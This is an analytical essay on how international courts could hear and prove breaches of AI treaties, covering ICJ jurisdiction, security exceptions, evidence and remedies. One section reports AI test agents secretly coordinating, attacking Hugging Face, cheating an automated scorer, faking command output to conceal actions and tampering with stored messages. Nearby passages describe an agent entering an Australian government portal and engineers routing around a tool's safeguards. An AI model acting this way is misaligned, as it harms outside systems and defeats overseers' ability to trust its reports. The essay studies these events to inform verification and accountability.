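On 19 November 2026 the court found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, and held that The Gambia could claim reparations on behalf of the victims. South Africa had by then used the same route to sue Israel over Gaza, as the International Bar Association's *ICJ hears Rohingya genocide allegations in case expected to set legal precedent* notes. Governments that don't want to sue can intervene in a case another state has brought. Eleven states did so in The Gambia's case, according to *ICJ*, a case history by IIMM, the UN body that collects evidence on Myanmar.

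This reasoning applies less clearly to an AI treaty. Torture and genocide treaties protect people, whereas arms limits are closer to a bargain, in which each side gives something up because the others do. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, covered such bargains in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under the articles, when obligations are so interdependent that one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others, each of them counts as injured. The commission's example is a disarmament treaty. A cap on training runs fits well, because one state's secret run would remove the other states' reason to comply.

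A treaty could spare claimants from relying on analogy by stating, "Each party owes the obligations in this treaty to every other party. Any party may bring a claim for a breach, whether or not the breach has specially affected it." It would also need a clause that lets either side take a dispute to a named court, and a ban on reservations to that clause. Otherwise many parties would be in Bangladesh's position, with a right but no court that could hear their claim. These provisions would not help other countries if the United States and China made a treaty only with each other, because those countries would not be parties to it.

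### States that are not in the courtroom

In 1943 German forces took gold from Rome that belonged to the National Bank of Albania. After the war Italy claimed it from France, the United Kingdom and the United States, arguing that Albania owed Italy compensation for seizing the bank. The ICJ refused to decide the claim in 1954 because it would first have had to rule on whether Albania had wronged Italy, and Albania had not agreed to take part. The Monetary Gold rule, named after that case, stops the court from deciding a claim when it would first have to judge a state that has not agreed to take part.

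Britain invoked the Monetary Gold rule against the Marshall Islands, arguing that the case involved the essential interests of the other nuclear powers. Crawford found this the most plausible of Britain's remaining objections, since a state cannot negotiate alone. But he thought a state could breach a duty to negotiate by its own conduct, and that the court could find such a breach without ordering the absent governments to do anything. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Bhandari*, Bhandari agreed with Britain that there was no dispute but wanted the court to decide the Monetary Gold objection too. The court did not, so nobody knows how the rule applies to a duty that states can fulfil only together, such as a promise to negotiate limits on AI.

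Whether a court can hear other AI claims depends largely on how the claimant frames them. Suppose a country sells chips to a neighbour, which uses them to break a treaty's cap on training runs. A claim that the seller helped the neighbour break the treaty would require a finding against the neighbour, so it fails if the neighbour has not accepted the court's jurisdiction. A claim that the seller neglected its own duty to check where its chips go would probably survive. The same applies to a strike in which one ally supplied the drone and another supplied the software that chose the target. Drafters can make such claims easier to bring by giving each party duties that it can breach by itself.

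### Security exceptions

Even a state that has accepted a court's jurisdiction may argue that a security exception prevents the court from deciding the matter. Some exceptions are self-judging, meaning that the state itself decides what its security requires. The best-known example is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the core treaty of the WTO. It allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in three situations, one of which is war or another emergency in international relations.

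Russia relied on this exception after it restricted Ukrainian road and rail traffic across its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It argued that once a member invoked Article XXI, a WTO panel could not examine the matter. The United States, which was not a party to the dispute but could comment, agreed that the issue was not for judges to decide. The panel rejected this argument in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). It read the words "which it considers" as applying to the member's choice of measure, but held that a panel could decide for itself whether one of the three situations existed. A member could largely define its own essential security interests, but had to do so in good faith, and its measures had to be at least plausible as a way of protecting those interests.

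Russia still won, because the panel found that its relations with Ukraine had amounted to an emergency since 2014 and that the restrictions were not too remote from that emergency. The panel claimed the power to review security measures but applied an undemanding test. An AI power could probably pass that test whenever relations with its rival were bad enough, which is also when the rival would be most likely to sue.

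The United States has never accepted that the WTO can review a member's national security decisions. In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against the steel and aluminium tariffs it had imposed on national security grounds, finding no emergency in international relations to justify them. The United States rejected the rulings as beyond the WTO's authority and said it would keep the tariffs. That same month, China complained to the WTO about US export controls on advanced chips, the closest thing yet to an international case about frontier AI. The United States again replied that the WTO was not the place for security questions, and no panel has ruled on the complaint.

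The ICJ has been about as cautious as the 2019 panel. In 2008 it decided a case in which France had refused to give Djibouti a judicial file, relying on a treaty that allowed refusal where a state "considers" that its security or other essential interests are at risk. The court left France wide discretion, subject to good faith, but found that France had breached another article of the treaty, which required it to give reasons. Drafters of an AI treaty could likewise combine a broad security exception with a duty to give reasons for using it. A government that would never let judges decide what its security requires might still accept that duty, and a panel can check whether the government has given its reasons.

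Leaving out the words "it considers" makes a bigger difference, because judges can then decide for themselves whether a measure protected security. The national security exclusion in the Council of Europe's AI convention leaves them out, but this has little practical effect because the convention has no court clause.

### Military activities at sea

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has a rare compulsory procedure that lets one party start a case against another without the other's further consent. But Article 298 lets a party opt out of the procedure for disputes about military activities. China and Russia have done so, and the United States has never joined the convention.

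Tribunals have had to decide what counts as military activity. In 2016 the arbitral tribunal in the Philippines' case against China over the South China Sea declined to judge a stand-off between a small Philippine marine detachment and Chinese government ships at Second Thomas Shoal, because it regarded the stand-off as plainly military. It judged China's construction of artificial islands because China had insisted their purpose was civilian. It also judged the dangerous manoeuvres of Chinese law enforcement vessels near Scarborough Shoal. After Russia seized three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait in 2018, the Law of the Sea Tribunal in Hamburg provisionally treated the incident as closer to law enforcement than to a military operation and ordered Russia to release the vessels. Arbitrators later held that the opening part of the encounter had been military.

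Jurisdiction over an autonomous vessel would therefore depend on what it was doing and for whom. The opt-out would block a claim if an uncrewed Chinese warship fired on a Philippine one, but a tribunal could probably hear the case if an uncrewed coastguard cutter rammed a fishing boat near Scarborough Shoal. The cutter's government would then have a reason to call the mission military, though it might not want to do so publicly.

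### Asking for an opinion

An advisory opinion avoids the problem of consent because it has no respondent. The General Assembly and the Security Council may ask the ICJ about any legal question. UN agencies may ask only with the Assembly's authorisation, and only about questions within their own field.

The court applied that limit strictly on 8 July 1996, when it dealt with two requests about nuclear weapons. The World Health Organization (WHO) had asked whether using them in war would break international law, in view of their effects on health and the environment. The court refused to answer, by eleven votes to three. It reasoned that the WHO's job was to deal with the health effects of such weapons, which were the same whether or not the use was lawful.

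The General Assembly had asked whether international law permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstances, and the court voted thirteen to one to answer. It said that threat or use would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not say whether this held in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. That part of the opinion passed on the president's casting vote after the judges split seven to seven. All the judges agreed that states must pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and conclude them. The Assembly has repeated that finding every year since, and the Marshall Islands tried to build its case on it. An opinion can supply a rule for a later lawsuit, but the claimant still needs the other state's consent to the court's jurisdiction and a dispute with that state.

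A question about autonomous weapons would therefore have to come from the General Assembly. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that works on AI standards, can request opinions, but a request about weapons would probably fail, as the WHO's did. The Assembly affirmed in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) that the UN Charter, the law of war and human rights law apply to these systems. It could ask the court what these laws require when a machine selects the target.

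The General Assembly could in principle find the votes to ask the court about AI. Its 1994 request about nuclear weapons passed by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) reported a committee vote of 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, for a resolution on autonomous weapons. *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) describes how that resolution set up consultations in New York in 2025, but its supporters did not necessarily want to involve judges. Since 2024, no government appears to have proposed that the Assembly ask the court about autonomous weapons or any other use of AI.

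Requests for advisory opinions have become more common. The one made in 2024 was the fourth since 2023, according to the United Nations, and 96 states took part in the hearings in one case. ASIL's *The ICJ’s Opinion on Climate Change* explains that in its 2025 opinion the court rejected Russian, British and American arguments for reading the question narrowly and looked beyond the climate treaties to general international law. The court could take the same approach to autonomous weapons even if the Geneva talks never produce a treaty.

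Campaigners might still hesitate, because the judges could conclude that existing law already covers these weapons, which is Russia's argument against new rules, or could leave the law on self-defence unsettled, as the court did in 1996. The Assembly would also do better to ask a general question than to ask who was to blame for a particular clash. In 1923 the ICJ's predecessor refused to give an opinion on a dispute between Finland and Soviet Russia, partly because Russia would not take part and the court could not establish the facts without it. The ICJ has never used its discretion to refuse a request, but a disputed AI incident would give it a reason to do so.

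### What a court could hear today

Almost no court could hear a claim about military AI against the United States or China. Neither the promise that their presidents reportedly made in Shenzhen nor their incident channel provides for a court. If Chinese forces used AI to choose the victims of a genocide, the ICJ could not hear the case without China's consent, though it could hear the same claim against Russia. China's best-known exposure to legal claims is over uncrewed vessels doing civilian work at sea.

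The ICJ could also hear a case between two states whose declarations accepting its jurisdiction both cover the dispute. A country whose civilians died in an autonomous attack could then bring a claim under the general law of war, without needing an AI treaty. But few of the 75 states with declarations are likely to fight one another, and those that might, such as India and Pakistan, have reservations that would block such a case.

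No court could hear a case about a secret frontier training run, because no treaty in force limits the size of a run. A new treaty would have to set that limit and give a court jurisdiction over it. If the treaty also let any party sue, barred reservations and allowed the court to review security exceptions, the United States and China would have to accept much that they have refused for decades. They might be more willing to accept a court for a few narrow duties, such as reporting an incident or admitting an inspector, where judges could rule without assessing a military programme.

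Even a claim that gets past every objection can take years to decide. The Gambia filed its case in November 2019, won an interim order about ten weeks later, and waited seven years for the judgment.

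## Proving a breach when the facts are secret

A state whose case survives those objections must still prove that the prohibited act took place and that the accused state is responsible, either because it committed the act itself or because it failed in a duty to prevent it. In the clash at sea, responsibility would be easy to establish, because a navy is part of the state. It would be harder to show that no officer gave the order, because the accused navy would hold the only records of any order. In the case of a secret training run, a claimant would have to discover the run and then find out whether a government or a company was behind it.

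The state that alleges a fact normally has to prove it. The ICJ has no single standard of proof, but it demands more certainty for graver charges. A treaty could set its own standard. A low standard would catch more violators but also condemn more innocent states, so other governments would learn less from each ruling.

The court makes some allowance for facts that a claimant cannot prove. In a case decided in 2010, Guinea complained that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had expelled a Guinean businessman without the protections the law required. The court did not expect Guinea to prove that those protections had not been provided, because officials who follow a procedure can usually produce the paperwork. The same reasoning would help a state that accuses a navy of letting a machine attack on its own, because the navy should have a record of the approval if an officer gave it.

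### The mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, in a channel that the Royal Navy had swept and thought safe. Forty-four sailors died. Albania denied laying the mines or knowing about them. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible, although it never established who had laid the mines.

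Britain suggested that Albania had laid the mines, but offered no evidence, and Albania had no navy. Britain also argued that two Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's agreement. A former Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two ships in the port of Šibenik a few days before the explosions. The court sent experts to Šibenik to check his story. It decided that even if he was right, this did not prove that the ships had laid mines off Albania with the certainty that such a serious charge required.

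Britain won on the more modest claim that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania noticing. The court held that a state's control of its waters does not prove that it knows what happens there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But a foreign victim can rarely collect direct evidence inside another state's territory, so the court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", as long as the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

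Albania had watched the channel closely and had fired on British cruisers there in May. When the minefield was discovered, it protested about the British minesweepers but not about the mines, and it opened no inquiry. The court appointed three naval officers, from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, as experts. They estimated that the minelayers would have needed at least two hours and passed within about 500 metres of the coast. Two of the officers went to Albania and, on a moonless night in January 1949, tested whether lookouts at a monastery would notice a small blacked-out motor vessel. Observers heard it at 1,800 metres and saw it at 570. By eleven votes to five, the court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. Albanian lookouts had reported the ships almost two hours before the first explosion.

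Krylov, in *Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov*, doubted that indirect evidence could ever make one state responsible to another. Judge Zoričić objected more specifically that the experts' conclusion depended on unproved conditions, since nobody knew the date of the minelaying or the weather that night, and the monastery was 2,000 metres from the nearest mine. He also attributed Albania's odd behaviour to the inexperience of a new government. His objection to the boat trial was fair, but inexperience hardly explains why a government that fired on passing ships did not object to someone mining its waters.

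A claimant could use the same reasoning about a secret training run. Even if it could not prove who ran the chips, it could argue that the government must have known about a large data centre that drew power from the national grid for months.

### Documents that a state withholds

In the Corfu case, Albania complained in turn that the British ships had come to intimidate it and to study its coastal defences. The court asked Britain for the ships' orders. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about them. The judges could have inferred from this that the orders supported Albania's complaint. Instead they relied on what the ships had done and found by fourteen votes to two that the passage was lawful, so Britain's refusal did not harm its case on this point.

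The same problem arose when Bosnia sued Serbia at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) for genocide over the 1992–95 war, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. To show that Belgrade had directed those forces, Bosnia wanted the minutes of the Supreme Defence Council, which oversaw the Yugoslav army. Belgrade had given the minutes to the UN war crimes tribunal that was trying Slobodan Milošević, but passages were blacked out in the public version. According to a press report reproduced in memoria.cat's *Srebrenica, la vergonya d'Europa*, the tribunal's prosecutors spent two years obtaining the documents. Lawyers said that Belgrade's representatives invoked national security but were open about wanting the cuts to protect Serbia's case at the ICJ.

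Bosnia asked the International Court of Justice to order Serbia to produce the full text, but the court declined. In IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?*, Bosnia's representative, Sakib Softić, recalled the court saying it already had enough evidence. The court's judgment, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007), required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges this grave. The court found that Serbia had neither committed genocide nor been complicit in it, but had failed to prevent it at Srebrenica.

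Al-Khasawneh (2007) argued in *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh* that the court should have demanded the unedited minutes or, if Serbia refused, drawn inferences more freely. This criticism seems right, because judges who insist on conclusive proof should at least ask for the documents most likely to contain it. In the court's defence, Bosnia had a great deal of other material from the war crimes tribunal, and a blacked-out passage may have nothing to do with the case. But the court's statute lets it ask for documents and formally note a refusal, so it could have asked Serbia for the unedited minutes.

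Drafters of an AI treaty can avoid relying on the judges' willingness to draw an inference. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests two ways to deal with a state that won't cooperate with verification. The treaty could presume that the state has broken the main rule, as nuclear non-proliferation practice sometimes does, or it could make the refusal itself a breach. A panel could easily establish the refusal by checking whether the state let the inspectors in or handed over the logs.

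### What a panel could learn about a training run

To verify a limit on training, a panel needs to know whether a state used its declared chips as it said and whether it has undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the US research organisation RAND, identify six largely independent ways to check, which they call layers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers much of the same ground and gives rough estimates of readiness. Scher later led the MIRI draft. Both reports rest on analysis and interviews rather than trials against a government trying to cheat. The table combines their assessments.

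| Method | What a panel could learn | Limits | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register, checked by inspectors and cameras | How many declared chips exist and where they are | Requires access to data centres and control of smuggling | Could start at once if states admit inspectors |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is, without a visit | Anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location | Probably needs more secure chips |
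| Security features inside chips | What each chip ran, from logs | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers | Some versions are common, but insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps and power sensors in data centres | Whether chip activity matches what the state declared | Each side must trust the devices and the computers that analyse the data | Not ready, though one design might take under two years to build and test |
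| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Potentially any violation | Depends on how many people know, how loyal they are and how well they lie | Needs little preparation |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation, including hidden sites | Other states find it hard to check | States already do it |

The most informative approach is to account for a data centre's chip-hours. The data centre keeps a list of the jobs its chips have run. The verifier reruns parts of some of them on a separate cluster that both sides trust and checks that the results match. It then adds up the chip-hours that the verified jobs account for. If the remaining hours are too few for a banned run, the state is cleared. If thousands of chip-hours are unexplained, a panel has the kind of circumstantial evidence that the judges used against Albania.

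Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult in practice, because rival governments would have to build a cluster that neither could use to steal the other's secrets, and a determined state could disguise training as other work. A simpler measure is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Engineers could join 128 chips with fast links but give the group only a slow link to the outside, which could carry answers to users but not the traffic needed to train a large model across many groups. Inspectors could check the connections without seeing any code, and Scher and Thiergart expect this measure to need only minor changes to existing technology.

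They warn that most methods need years of research. But they think states could probably verify many agreements at short notice, because physical access can often replace missing technology. The main obstacle would then be political, since a government would have to let foreign inspectors into its most valuable data centres.

Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips running for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. The MIRI draft sets a much lower limit. By the draft's figures, 5,000 chips running for three months would perform almost forty times the operations it allows. A panel could therefore have good evidence about the largest runs but very little about a run just over the limit.

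A state might also hide chips. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a state might split a run among buildings that each look harmless. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

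### Weapons leave less to inspect

These methods rely on frontier training needing a lot of hardware in fixed places. But an autonomous weapon may need only a small computer, and it leaves its base. To monitor a model in use, a verifier has to know about every copy of it. Scher and Thiergart think one promising approach is to keep the model inside a closely watched data centre. Armed forces couldn't do that with a drone that has to choose targets after losing its radio link.

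A rule that a human must approve each attack also concerns what happened at one moment. The same drone might wait for approval or fire without it, depending on a software setting that its crew can change in seconds. Inspectors who examine the drone in peacetime can learn what it is able to do, but not whether it will wait for approval in battle. After an attack, wreckage might reveal the sensors and processor, and radio recordings might show that the drone had no link to an operator when it fired. The accused state could reply that an officer had approved the target before launch, and only that state's own logs would show what the officer saw and how long he had to decide.

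A treaty could require armed forces to record every approval and immediately send a neutral body a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. Arms control researchers have discussed arrangements like this for more than a decade. In a dispute, the state would hand over the record and the panel would check it against the code. This would let the state keep its records secret until someone complained, while preventing it from rewriting them undetected. But a state could still record a false approval initially, and a genuine approval would not show that the officer had understood what he was approving.

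*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states design their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to refuse instructions that would break a chosen treaty. The article says the technical problems are still unsolved. Even if engineers solved them, inspectors would have to confirm that the deployed version was the one they had tested, and a state at war would have strong reasons to keep inspectors away from its weapons.

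### Six days inside OpenAI

The best recent example of an outside investigation of AI behaviour did not involve a treaty. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what three outside researchers learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group.

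The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to solve as set, so they looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer. The investigators concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. They could work this out partly because OpenAI gave them around 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, which is evidence of a kind that investigators of human conspiracies rarely get.

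Hugging Face could establish much less on its own. Its team reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from its logs, but OpenAI had the explanation for them. Defense One (2026) reported that when Hugging Face's engineers tried to analyse the attack with OpenAI's tools, the tools' safeguards blocked them, so they used a Chinese model instead. A state that suffers an AI attack would be in the same position if the attacker's developer refused to help.

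OpenAI's help made a large difference. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and gave them a much fuller set, and each visit led to substantial changes in their report. To test whether the set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that they had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. Even with the company cooperating, the work took four weeks from agreement to publication, while the MIRI draft gives an accused government five days to explain itself.

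The evidence still had serious weaknesses. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked output, because agents had learned to run one command while appearing to run another. Agents had also gained control of part of the system that stored the messages before OpenAI copied them. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone had materially altered the messages, but could not rule it out. There was too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found many errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. Cotra later wrote, as quoted by Defense One, that "we've still only scratched the surface of what these agents did and why".

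OpenAI also chose the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its own inquiry. A claimant would care most about those subjects, because they bear on whether someone failed to prevent the attack.

### Whether a government would be responsible

Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the acts of its organs, including its armed forces and intelligence agencies, even when they exceed their orders. If a navy's drone malfunctions and fires, the navy cannot escape responsibility by blaming the software, although whether the shot broke a rule is a separate question. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that the acts of any AI agent a state deploys should count as that state's acts, and recommends that governments settle the point explicitly.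 The paper does not address agents deployed by private companies.

A private company's acts count as a state's only in limited circumstances, such as when the company exercises governmental authority, the state directs or controls the conduct, or the state later adopts it as its own. The ICJ interprets control strictly. In 1986 it found that the United States had armed, financed and trained the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. It did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because nobody had proved that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. The court applied the same test to Serbia in 2007. Al-Khasawneh preferred a looser test of overall control, which the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal had used for organised armed groups. A government contract with an AI company would not be enough under either test.

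The Hugging Face attack was therefore almost certainly not an act of the United States. There is no public evidence that any US agency directed it, and OpenAI did not intend it. Hugging Face is also an American company, so another state would first have to show that the attack affected its own rights, for example because the agents broke into servers on its territory.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal, so a foreign state had an obvious reason to complain. Attribution would fail for the same reason unless a US agency had been directing the agent. Australia would also have to show that the access broke international law, and governments disagree about whether entering a foreign computer without damaging it is unlawful. Britain has said since 2018 that no separate rule on sovereignty forbids it.

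Australia's better argument would rest on the duty to prevent. In the Corfu case, the court said that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. UN members adopted a similar voluntary norm for cyberspace in 2015. Australia would have to show that the US government knew of the danger, or should have known, and failed to take reasonable steps. That would have been difficult in June. OpenAI has since said that its agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May, but even if the company knew this at the time, that would not prove that the government did.

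Washington would find it harder to explain a similar incident in 2027, because the reports of August 2026 have made the risk public. Even then, the law on prevention is vague about what a government must do. In 2007 the court held Serbia to a demanding standard because Serbia had strong influence over the killers and did nothing, but the court limited its reasoning to genocide. An AI treaty could specify the duty, perhaps by requiring each government to supervise tests of hacking agents on its territory and to warn any country whose systems an agent has entered. The duty to warn would be the easiest to judge, since a panel could compare when the government learned of the intrusion with when it gave the warning.

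### Showing evidence without exposing its source

A state is often most reluctant to reveal the evidence most likely to persuade other governments. An intercepted message might prove that a ministry ordered a secret training run, but it would also reveal whose messages the claimant can read, and the accused state would then secure those communications. For years the United States withheld from Russia much of its evidence about a banned missile. An accused state may face a similar difficulty, because the logs that would prove its innocence could help a rival copy its model.

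Closed hearings solve only part of this. The ICJ can exclude the public but does not normally exclude the accused state, from which the claimant wants to hide its source. If only the judges see the evidence, the accused state cannot answer it and other governments cannot check the finding. British courts use security-cleared lawyers, known as special advocates, to challenge secret evidence on behalf of a person who is not allowed to see it. An AI treaty could appoint such lawyers from neutral countries, though a great power might not trust them with its secrets. Confidentiality can also keep evidence from another court that needs it, as happened with the Serbian minutes.

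Having vetted experts examine the secret material and report only their conclusions looks more promising. In the Corfu case, both parties could comment on the reports of the court's naval experts, and a panel on AI could allow the same. OpenAI and METR used a version of this approach. OpenAI let the report include only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but the investigators added a statement on whether the company had removed anything important to their conclusions. A neutral expert could have made a similar statement about the blacked-out parts of Serbia's minutes.

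Finding neutral experts in frontier AI would be harder than finding three naval officers, because much of the relevant experience is in a few American and Chinese companies. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 worth of its computing services for free. They also acknowledged that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that not wanting to discourage future cooperation had influenced how they drafted the report, though they stood by their conclusions. An international panel would need its own budget and computers, and staff who were not hoping to work for the companies they investigated.

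Secure chips might eventually let two governments run an agreed test on a secret model and see only the result. Basic versions exist, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a capable state.

For now, the most practical approach is to use intelligence to choose where to inspect. A government could give inspectors an address without revealing its source, and the panel would rely on what the inspectors found there. The accused state might still guess the source, and the method fails if that state can refuse the inspection, as China and the United States could under the MIRI draft.

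Britain dealt with that problem in 1946 by seizing the evidence. Three weeks after the explosions, it swept the Corfu Channel for mines against Albania's wishes, later saying it had feared they would disappear. The court ruled that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty, and rejected any right to seize evidence abroad because the strongest states would be the ones exercising that right. It still relied on the mines Britain had found. If a government hacked a foreign data centre and copied its logs, a court might likewise rule against the intrusion but use the logs as evidence. But Britain had invited a French naval officer to watch the sweep. Without such a witness to the copying, the accused state would say that its rival had forged the logs.

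## What a declaratory ruling does in law

A state that proves another state broke an AI agreement may get only a declaratory judgment, which is a statement that the breach occurred. *The Declaratory Judgment in Recent Jurisprudence of the ICJ* (McIntyre, 2016) describes this as the ICJ's most common remedy. The judgment changes the legal position of both states, though less than the winner might hope, because most of the responses open to a wronged state under international law do not require a ruling.

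### Settling the argument for good

After the First World War, Poland took over a nitrate factory at Chorzów, in territory that Germany had ceded. In May 1926 the ICJ's predecessor declared that Poland's conduct towards the company that owned the factory did not conform to a convention between the two countries. Negotiations over compensation failed, so in February 1927 Germany went back to the court for damages. Poland then sued the company in a Polish court, asking it to declare that the company had never owned the factory. The Polish court reportedly ruled for Poland by default. If the international court had accepted that ruling, Poland could have argued that it owed nothing.

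Germany asked the Permanent Court of International Justice what its 1926 judgment on the Chorzow factory had settled. In *Interpretation of Judgments Nos. 7 and 8 (The Chorzow Factory)* (1927), the court answered, by eight votes to three, that the judgment was declaratory, meant "to ensure recognition of a situation at law, once and for all" and to bind both sides. The 1926 judgment had settled who owned the factory, so Poland could not reopen the question domestically.

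A government that loses a case about a secret training run might have its own regulator certify that the chips were used for weather modelling. The certificate would not affect the ruling, and the two sides could move on to discussing what should happen next.

*Dissenting Opinion by M. Anzilotti* (1927) held that only the operative part of a judgment, the formal conclusions at the end, is binding, and that the reasons are merely the argument leading to it. The majority also treated findings as binding if they were necessary to the conclusion. A tribunal on AI could avoid this dispute by including the essential facts, such as the site, dates and size of the run, in its formal conclusions.

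The ICJ can still revise a judgment meant to settle a question "once and for all." Its statute lets a party request revision within ten years of the judgment if the party discovers a decisive fact that neither it nor the court knew at the time. That could matter in AI cases, where a defector might reveal the real logs years later.

### When the declaration is the whole remedy

In July 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in Auckland harbour, killing a photographer. New Zealand imprisoned two of them. Under a 1986 settlement, based on a ruling by the UN Secretary-General, France apologised, paid $7 million and agreed to keep the two agents on the Pacific atoll of Hao for at least three years. France brought both home early, one because he was ill and the other after she became pregnant, and never sent them back.

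In the *Case Concerning Rainbow Warrior Affair* (1990), New Zealand asked an arbitral tribunal to order France to return two French officers to the island of Hao, arguing that a bare declaration would be "a statement of the obvious". The arbitrators found that France had committed several material breaches, but they refused to order the officers back. By a majority, they held that France's three-year duty to keep the officers on the island had ended in July 1989, and a tribunal cannot order a state to perform a duty that has expired. They awarded no money because New Zealand had not asked for any.

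The arbitrators instead held that their public condemnation of France was "appropriate satisfaction". Satisfaction is the usual remedy for an injury to a state's rights or dignity rather than its property, and it can also take the form of an apology. The arbitrators cited the ICJ's declaration that Britain's minesweeping in the Corfu Channel had violated Albania's sovereignty. They also recommended that France put $2 million into a fund for friendship between the two peoples.

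New Zealand had suffered no material loss from the officers' return, and the arbitrators did not require any. A state could therefore win a declaration about a training run that harmed nobody. But France had stayed in breach until its obligation expired, and a government that broke a three-year pause on large training runs could do the same. Drafters can prevent this by providing that time spent in breach does not count towards the term.

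The ICJ's Pulp Mills case is closer to the kind of case an AI agreement is likely to produce. Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the river it shares with Argentina. A 1975 treaty required it to inform a joint river commission first and to notify Argentina of its plans. According to the court's case summary, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)*, Uruguay issued the first environmental authorisations without informing the commission. The International Court of Justice (2010) found by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties, and held that this finding was itself sufficient satisfaction. By eleven votes to three, it found no breach of the duties to protect the river itself. The court refused Argentina's request to have the one completed mill dismantled, and the mill is still running.

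Maljean-Dubois and Richard, in *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*, call the court's division between procedural and substantive duties artificial and criticize it for ruling out any remedy beyond satisfaction. Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma similarly argued in dissent that where procedure is essential to protecting the environment, a breach of it should affect the finding on substance. The International Court of Justice (2010) itself acknowledged that the two kinds of duty are functionally linked in preventing harm. The critics have a point, because notification is meant to let the neighbouring state object before construction begins.

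Suppose an AI agreement caps the size of training runs and requires notice before any run above a lower threshold. One party gives no notice, finishes the run and then shows that it stayed under the cap. A tribunal that followed Pulp Mills would declare a breach of the duty to notify but order no remedy affecting the model. The claimant would win easily, since the lack of notice is enough to prove the breach, but it would have lost its chance to inspect. If the parties want more than a declaration, they should write the consequence into the treaty, for example by requiring a state that gave no notice to halt the run until inspectors have visited.

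### Stopping the breach

Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state in breach must stop, make reparation, and offer guarantees against repetition if the circumstances call for them. These duties arise from the breach itself, whether or not there is a ruling. A ruling mainly removes the state's excuse that it honestly believed its conduct was lawful. If the ruling comes from the ICJ, the state must also comply with it under the UN Charter.

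International courts rarely order a state to guarantee that it will not repeat a breach. In Pulp Mills, the International Court of Justice refused Argentina's request for such a guarantee because it presumes that a state will not repeat conduct the court has declared unlawful. That presumption is less safe when the states are rivals in an AI race.

McIntyre asks whether differences between obligations, or between breaches, coherently explain why the court sometimes stops at a declaration and sometimes goes further. Timing seems to explain much of it. In 2012 the court told Senegal to prosecute Hissène Habré without further delay if it did not extradite him, and in 2014 it told Japan to revoke its Antarctic whaling permits. Both breaches were still going on when it ruled. The Rainbow Warrior tribunal had already said that a tribunal can order a state to stop only if the unlawful conduct continues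 and the rule is still in force.

The wording of an AI treaty could determine whether a tribunal may order anything about a finished model. If the treaty bans only the training run, the breach ends when the run does. If it also bans keeping the model, the breach lasts as long as the state has a copy, and a tribunal could order the state to delete it.

### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may commit against another to make that state stop a breach. A government might withhold chips it had promised to deliver, or suspend the other side's inspections of its own data centres. It must normally first call on the other state to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. The measure must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must end once the other state complies.

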